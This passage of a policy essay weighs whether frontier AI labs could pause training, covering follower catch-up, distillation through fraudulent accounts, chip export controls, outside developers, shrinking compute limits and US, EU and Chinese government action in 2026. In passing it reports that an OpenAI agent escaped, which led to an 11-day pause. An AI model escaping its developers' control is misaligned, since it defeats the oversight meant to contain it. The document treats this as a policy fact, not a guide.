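These estimates show when the leaders passed a certain point, not how long a follower would need to catch up if the leaders stopped. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to a gap of eight points on its index, where the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A follower improving at that rate would need almost seven months to close the gap. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests that followers could catch up sooner. It measures the length of the software tasks that models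 can complete, and finds that open models are 4.4 months behind but double their task length every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, if the leaders stopped, open developers would catch up in about three months.

It is also unclear which lead matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never says what a lead consists of. One country might have AI that is better at mathematics while the other uses AI in more of its factories. For a pause, the lead that matters is probably in automating AI research, because a rival that got ahead there could keep speeding up its progress.

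### Why followers might slow down too

Followers learn from the leaders by reading their papers, hiring their staff and seeing from each release what is possible, so they lose some of this help when the leaders stop. For this reason, *America First* argues that pacing American labs would probably slow the development of open models elsewhere. In Gan's figures, a follower six months behind takes a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped, so on average it moves at half the leader's earlier speed.

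The most disputed form of copying is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's models. They paid for each difficult answer once and could reuse it as often as they liked.

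On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. American officials had raised the matter in July at talks in Chengdu, where Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitment. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

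A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody has published figures that would settle this. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Tokenfeed. But distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the developer still needs a strong model to train. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a House committee, described the Chinese companies' own work on efficiency, such as models that use only some of their parameters for each fragment of text. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers now build products on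 Chinese open models, which they would be unlikely to do if the models were just poor copies. Distillation probably explains a good part of the catch-up in post-training and much less of it in pre-training.

If Washington is right, the case against a pause is weaker, because developers who depend on American outputs would have nothing left to copy once they caught up. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If Chinese engineers have done most of the work themselves, they would be better able to overtake a leader that had stopped. Either way, any slowdown among rivals might come late, because a pause on training would leave existing American models on sale for them to distill until they caught up.

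### Where the chips come from

Governments can also slow followers by limiting their supply of chips. This is possible because a few companies control each step of production, and nearly all of them are in countries allied with the United States or friendly to it.

| Step | Main companies | Governments best placed to restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon** | ASML | Netherlands, United States |
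| **Other chip-making tools** | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| **Manufacture of processors** | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| **High-speed memory** | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| **Design of AI chips** | Nvidia, Google, AMD | United States |
| **Data centres** | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others | The country where the building stands |

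Lithography is the narrowest point in the chip supply chain. ASML is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips efficiently, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to send one to China. The United States also has influence far beyond its borders, because it claims the right to control foreign products that depend on its technology. ASML's machines contain American parts, and nearly every chip factory uses American tools.

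China is trying to build its own version of this chain. Its largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, makes AI processors with older lithography machines, but more slowly and with more waste. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced a working chip. The longer a pause lasted, the less its organisers could rely on other countries' control of lithography machines.

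The companies in this chain have shown little restraint of their own. More than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 were to China, mostly of older machines it could still export. When the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips in 2022, Nvidia designed slightly weaker ones that complied with the rules. Companies have so far left it to governments to restrict sales, because a supplier that refuses a customer loses revenue and a competitor may take the order.

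### How well export controls have worked

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again with a rule against a common way around them, in which Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries instead of buying them. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule covers sales to independent data centres abroad. Exporters need a licence if a data centre provides "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) reports that they also need one to ship to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore or Brazil. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes'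 *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The government still allows exports of the H200, one generation older, case by case. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), criticism of Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and doubts about whether the company had obeyed the existing rules helped the package advance.

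The controls have limited China's computing power more than they have held back its models. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, is forecast to provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis cited by Anthropic and reported by The Decoder. Yet several Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier. Early in 2025 Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that China had one company able to make frontier or near-frontier models, and that its future would depend on how many chips it could get. By late 2026, despite the chip shortage, a different Chinese company, Moonshot, had the best open-weight model.

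Besides distillation, Anthropic blames smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Since 2024, the American government has been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, as part of an inquiry into firms suspected of diverting them to China. If investigators need two years to trace the chips in one case, outsiders could build a large cluster during a six-month pause before anyone proved it. Tracking devices on the chips might shorten the search, but they are not ready for wide use.

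America's advantage in chips might matter most after a pause. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the country's real strength is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than being a few months ahead. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which would let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. Suppose American companies with an eight-month lead stopped for a year and ended up four months behind. At 1.9 times their rivals' speed, they would gain 0.9 months every month and catch up in about four and a half months.

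This assumes that being behind does not slow the Americans down. If better Chinese models had sped up Chinese research in the meantime, the Americans would take longer to recover, or might never recover. Parrack was also writing about pacing, in which American labs never stop. He warns that China could eliminate much of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's parameters, so he wants companies to use the extra time to improve their security. A pause would give thieves longer to steal the leading models before better ones replaced them, but it would also free engineers to work on protecting them.

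### Outsiders at home

Some developers outside the agreement would be American. Amazon, for example, is not one of the four labs whose leaders endorsed pacing. On 1 December it published the weights of a model called Ergo, and Raschka found that Ergo had reached a level Claude Fable 5 had passed 175 days earlier. If an American pause lasted six months and left Amazon out, Amazon could catch up with the frontier by the end of it, even if no Chinese company made progress.

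New companies can enter the race quickly because investors will fund a well-known researcher who has nothing to sell yet. Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI staff, raised about $2 billion in 2025 before releasing a product. Its chief scientist, John Schulman, co-founded OpenAI and later worked at Anthropic. He signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter asking for tools to slow development, and said he would like labs to start designing these tools voluntarily before the government gets involved. Thinking Machines may therefore be willing to join an agreement, but later entrants may not be.

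A pause might even create new developers, because researchers who disliked waiting could leave and start a company that had not signed the agreement. Their old employer could sue if they took documents or used its trade secrets, but California, where most of these companies are, does not enforce clauses that forbid staff to work for a competitor. The labs would also risk legal trouble if they agreed not to hire one another's staff. In 2010 the Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other companies give up agreements not to recruit each other's employees.

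Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A pause would neither remove that danger nor stop people from training such models further, which costs far less than building one from scratch.

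A pause could still limit what people can download next if the developers took part, including foreign companies. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of GLM, released major versions in February, June and August 2026, according to *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). Zhipu also signed the voluntary promises at Seoul, so private agreements may be able to include Chinese companies, but the signatories had no way to punish a breach. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

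### A limit that weakens every year

More outsiders could reach the frontier as training became cheaper. Suppose the agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and a run of that size would produce a model the companies consider too dangerous. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, and the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, the computing cost of training that model falls by about three-quarters a year.

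| Years into the pause | Operations needed for the same model | H100-class chips needed to finish in 100 days | Cost of that much hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10²⁷ | 116,000 | $3.6 billion |
| **1** | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 39,000 | $850 million |
| **2** | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 13,000 | $200 million |
| **3** | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 | $47 million |

At the start, only a handful of companies could afford to build the model the agreement was written to prevent. After a year, the first $2 billion that Thinking Machines raised would cover the hardware twice over. After three years, hundreds of companies could pay for it, and building the model would use less than 4% of the computation the agreement allowed, so the rule would still be in force but would no longer prevent anyone from building it.

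To keep the rule equally strict, the companies would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. Each cut would bring more developers under the limit, many of whom had no part in the agreement. This would hardly matter for a six-month pause, because the computation needed to train an equally capable model would fall by only about 40%.

Methods might improve more slowly if the pause also covered large experiments, or faster if AI systems did more of the research. If methods improved twice as fast, the computation needed would fall to a ninth each year, and the limit would weaken as much in 18 months as it does in three years in the table. Outsiders would not immediately benefit from methods the leaders kept secret, but staff who left would take some of those methods with them.

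### Which outsiders a contract can reach

Companies in the agreement can restrain an outside developer by contract only if it wants something from them. They therefore have some influence over their customers and almost none over anyone else.

| Outsider | What companies can do by contract | What takes a state |
|---|---|---|
| **An established American developer that refuses to join** | Offer it a reason to sign | Make it stop |
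| **A newcomer that rents or buys chips** | Attach conditions to new supplies, at some legal risk | License all large training runs |
| **Staff who leave** | Protect documents and trade secrets | Restrict the work itself |
| **People with a downloaded model** | Nothing | Punish harmful uses, but not recall the model |
| **A Chinese developer** | Refuse to serve it and block its accounts | Limit its chips, or agree with Beijing that it will stop |

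Companies could restrain newcomers more effectively than other outsiders. Few newcomers own a large data centre, so Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia together could probably prevent most of them from training a frontier model by refusing to supply them. But courts are hostile to competitors who agree to cut off another company's supplies, and Amazon would have to enforce a pause that it had not joined. A government licence requirement for large training runs would avoid both problems.

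Contracts do much less to restrain Chinese developers. In September 2025 Anthropic barred majority-Chinese-owned companies from its services, wherever they operate. Its executive Tarun Chhabra told a Senate committee that no other frontier company had done so (Chhabra 2025). Five months after the ban, Anthropic reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Refusing service may slow distillation, but it does not stop a company from training its own models on its own chips.

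Export controls would not stop it either, though they could limit the size of its training runs. They also pose a risk to a pause, because they could provoke China. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead might convince Beijing that it is running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 report that China could respond by moving against Taiwan or disrupting American AI projects. American companies and their government can probably protect a lead of several months during a short pause. A pause of a year or more would require China's developers to stop as well, and only the Chinese government could make them.

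## What governments have been willing to do

By early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had agreed to make its developers pause, although both had become more involved in AI safety since Pichai spoke. Most of what they have done falls under one of the five jobs a pause might need a government to do.

| Job | What governments had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
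| **Permit an agreement** | The Trump administration dismissed the labs' request for antitrust cover |
| **Check compliance** | American states and the European Union require companies to disclose risks and incidents |
| **Punish defection** | They can fine companies that break disclosure and safety rules, but have no pause to enforce |
| **Restrain outsiders at home** | No government had ordered all its frontier developers to stop |
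| **Bargain abroad** | The United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |

### Trump's answer to the labs

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's first essay. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that the warnings about AI were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but complained that "negative forces" were raising the subject. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium the same day, arguing that China would overtake America. He said he wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer, although they had just asked Washington for help.

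The next morning Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In the same post, which Chitwood quotes in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart* (2026), he said his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". This was partly a boast, but the government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June. Trump therefore accepted state power over AI companies but wanted to use it case by case, which gives a company no assurance that its rivals will have to stop when it does.

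### The White House accord

On 29 September, Pichai and five other executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The others were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Trump signed it too. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up when they train and deploy frontier models:

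1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

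The accord covers training as well as release, so its auditors could in principle examine the training that a pause would stop. But none of the four layers specifies when a company must stop. OpenAI signed nine days after one of its agents escaped, while training of its most capable models was on hold, and the accord did not require it to continue the hold.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The measures are voluntary for now, but the companies accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn them into law. Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the text includes no consequences for a company that breaks its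 commitments. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. If so, a rival would learn less from the accord's auditors than from what METR was able to publish about Anthropic.

This loosely fits the government involvement that Pichai had in mind in 2023, since a president had gathered the companies to discuss the dangers of their work. But the government gave no legal permission, sent no inspectors, threatened no fines, and left companies that had not signed free to carry on. It only brought the companies together, which is a sixth job for governments and a useful one. Zuckerberg and Huang had both rejected a coordinated slowdown, yet they signed the same document as Amodei 17 days after his essay. A president may be able to get a signature from a company that would ignore an invitation from its competitors, but he would still need to ask for a pause,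 and Trump asked for the opposite.

Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks, who did not sign it, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks's reading is closer to the text. Anthropic had already gone further than the third layer by announcing that it would give outside evaluators employee-like access.

### What the states require

American states have passed binding laws, but these deal mainly with disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains similar duties but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and requires annual independent audits of large frontier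 developers starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July as the first state law to require such audits.

The deadlines matter because the pauses of 2026 were short. If the escape that led to OpenAI's 11-day pause in September counted as a critical safety incident in California, OpenAI could have paused, resumed and still had four days left to report it to the state. Under New York's deadline, it would have had to report the escape during the pause.

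SB 53 could do more for a pause than legislators probably intended. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If a company's framework said it would stop training under certain conditions, the state could penalize it for continuing. Several companies could adopt the same conditions, but doing so by agreement would raise the antitrust problem again. A company can also revise its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and explains the change. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause.

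The fines are also tiny by the standards of frontier AI. A $1 million penalty, also New York's maximum for a first violation, is 1/200,000 of the fine needed to deter the secret $20 billion training run in the earlier example. Publicity probably deters companies more than the fine does, because investors and customers might punish a company more severely once they learned of the breach.

Most of these duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That protects start-ups, but it would also exempt a newcomer that has raised billions from investors and sold nothing. During a pause, such a company would be among the developers that the others most wanted monitored.

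None of this gives governments the power to order a halt, and politicians have twice turned down rules that came closer. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature approved a similar ban on dangerous releases in the RAISE Act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's existing law. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so even the milder laws face federal opposition.

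### Who could already order a stop

Governments have more power over releases than over training.

| | Can it stop a release? | Can it stop training? |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | It did so in June 2026, but has no general licensing law | No law designed for this, and emergency powers are untested |
| **European Union** | Yes, for models offered in the EU | Not directly |
| **China** | Yes, for services offered to the public | No published rule designed for this, but officials have great informal influence |

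In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president direct scarce materials to national defence. A president might try to use it to divert chips from a training run, but a court could well object that Congress never meant it for that. President Biden used the act more modestly in 2023, when he ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The order created the beginnings of an official register of large training runs, which is one of the things a pause would need, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

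The European Commission has clearer authority. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass a training threshold, normally 10²⁵ operations, so officials may hear about a large run before it ends. The Commission can evaluate such a model and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be more than $10 billion for Alphabet.

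The EU AI Act largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market, so an American company could obey an order to withdraw a model from Europe and go on training its successor in Texas. Losing European customers would still give the company a reason to negotiate, and no private auditor can apply that kind of pressure.

China's rules have a similar gap because they exempt models that a company uses only for its own research. Since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. In practice Chinese officials can go well beyond the written rules. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told the country's biggest technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. Officials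 could probably stop a training run in the same way, but foreigners would have trouble confirming that they had given the order.

A shortage of legal power is only part of the problem in all three places. Each government could seriously obstruct a developer it wanted to stop, but neither of the two that host nearly all frontier developers has said it wants training to stop.

### A request to pause cryptography research

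The American government has asked for at least one narrow pause. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The two labs had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it.

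The labs answered in a joint statement on 5 December that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. They may have agreed to more in private, but an unannounced pause would not reassure a third company deciding whether to stop as well.

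This request had several advantages over a general pause. It covered one field of research at two companies, it came from an agency with obvious expertise, and the labs had raised the matter themselves. Even so, it did not produce a public commitment to stop. The case is only days old, and it would support Pichai's position much more strongly if the agency had issued an order and the companies had obeyed. But the two competitors did settle quickly on a common position when a government approached them both.

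The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. This familiar objection about outsiders is strong here because finding a flaw in a code may take far less computing power than training a frontier model. The proposed exception for a small team also supports Jeremy Howard's fear about concentrated power. The agency wanted to be involved in the search for ways to break codes and was not asking everyone to stop it.

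### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. The first summit, in Beijing in May, led to a promise of better communication about AI risks. The second, in Washington in September, set up a regular dialogue and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) puts the two governments' announcements side by side. They match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. Both describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". Neither mentions the speed of development. China's government later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’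 for advancing AI* (2026). That wording does not suggest that China is preparing to stop.

Some people have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Nearly two months later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

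The Cold War comparison offers some encouragement. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. The hotline did not cause the treaty, which followed years of negotiation, but the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the same leaders into wanting both. Governments could also use an AI incident channel to tell each other promptly that a developer had paused or restarted.

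On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the next round to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could eventually help a pause, because two governments that wanted to stop at a dangerous capability would first need to agree on how to recognise it. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) shows that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development.

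Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention an agreement on guardrails, but it reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xi stated the aim more strongly than Trump has, but he set no limit and offered no inspections.

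The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation meant to suppress AI and would not allow it. Three days earlier, his government had tightened controls on advanced chips. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), Ng suggests why the two governments made slow progress on AI. Ng cites George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who says both sides may want to begin with something easier, such as farm trade, and build trust. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

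The talks are therefore at an earlier stage than the nuclear test negotiations were in 1958, when both sides already said they wanted to stop testing. Beijing has dismissed pacing as fearmongering and Trump has rejected a slowdown, each believing that the other country would gain from it. Gan's model suggests that a joint halt could leave both countries better off, but neither government has publicly proposed one to the other.

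### Congress and the voters

Before the midterm elections, the prospects for a federal law were poor. In September, Garekar described Congress as divided and inactive in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), and thought major safety legislation unlikely without a major incident first. In November the Democrats won control of Congress, which makes hearings and subpoenas more likely from January. It does not make a compulsory pause much more likely, because Trump can veto bills until January 2029 and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Amodei's speed limit and the much stricter bill from Sanders and Casar both face this obstacle, unless supporters can attach their measure to something Trump wants to sign.

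The public is more willing than politicians to slow AI development. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties' supporters, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Those who said "too fast" may not want a complete stop, and might be content with a slower pace or better regulation.

Pollsters asked about a pause in 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute's letter. YouGov found that 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it. The gap suggests that many people had no settled opinion and responded to the wording. Support might also fall if a question mentioned China, as Trump and Johnson always do. But a president who wanted a pause would probably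 start with more public support than opposition.
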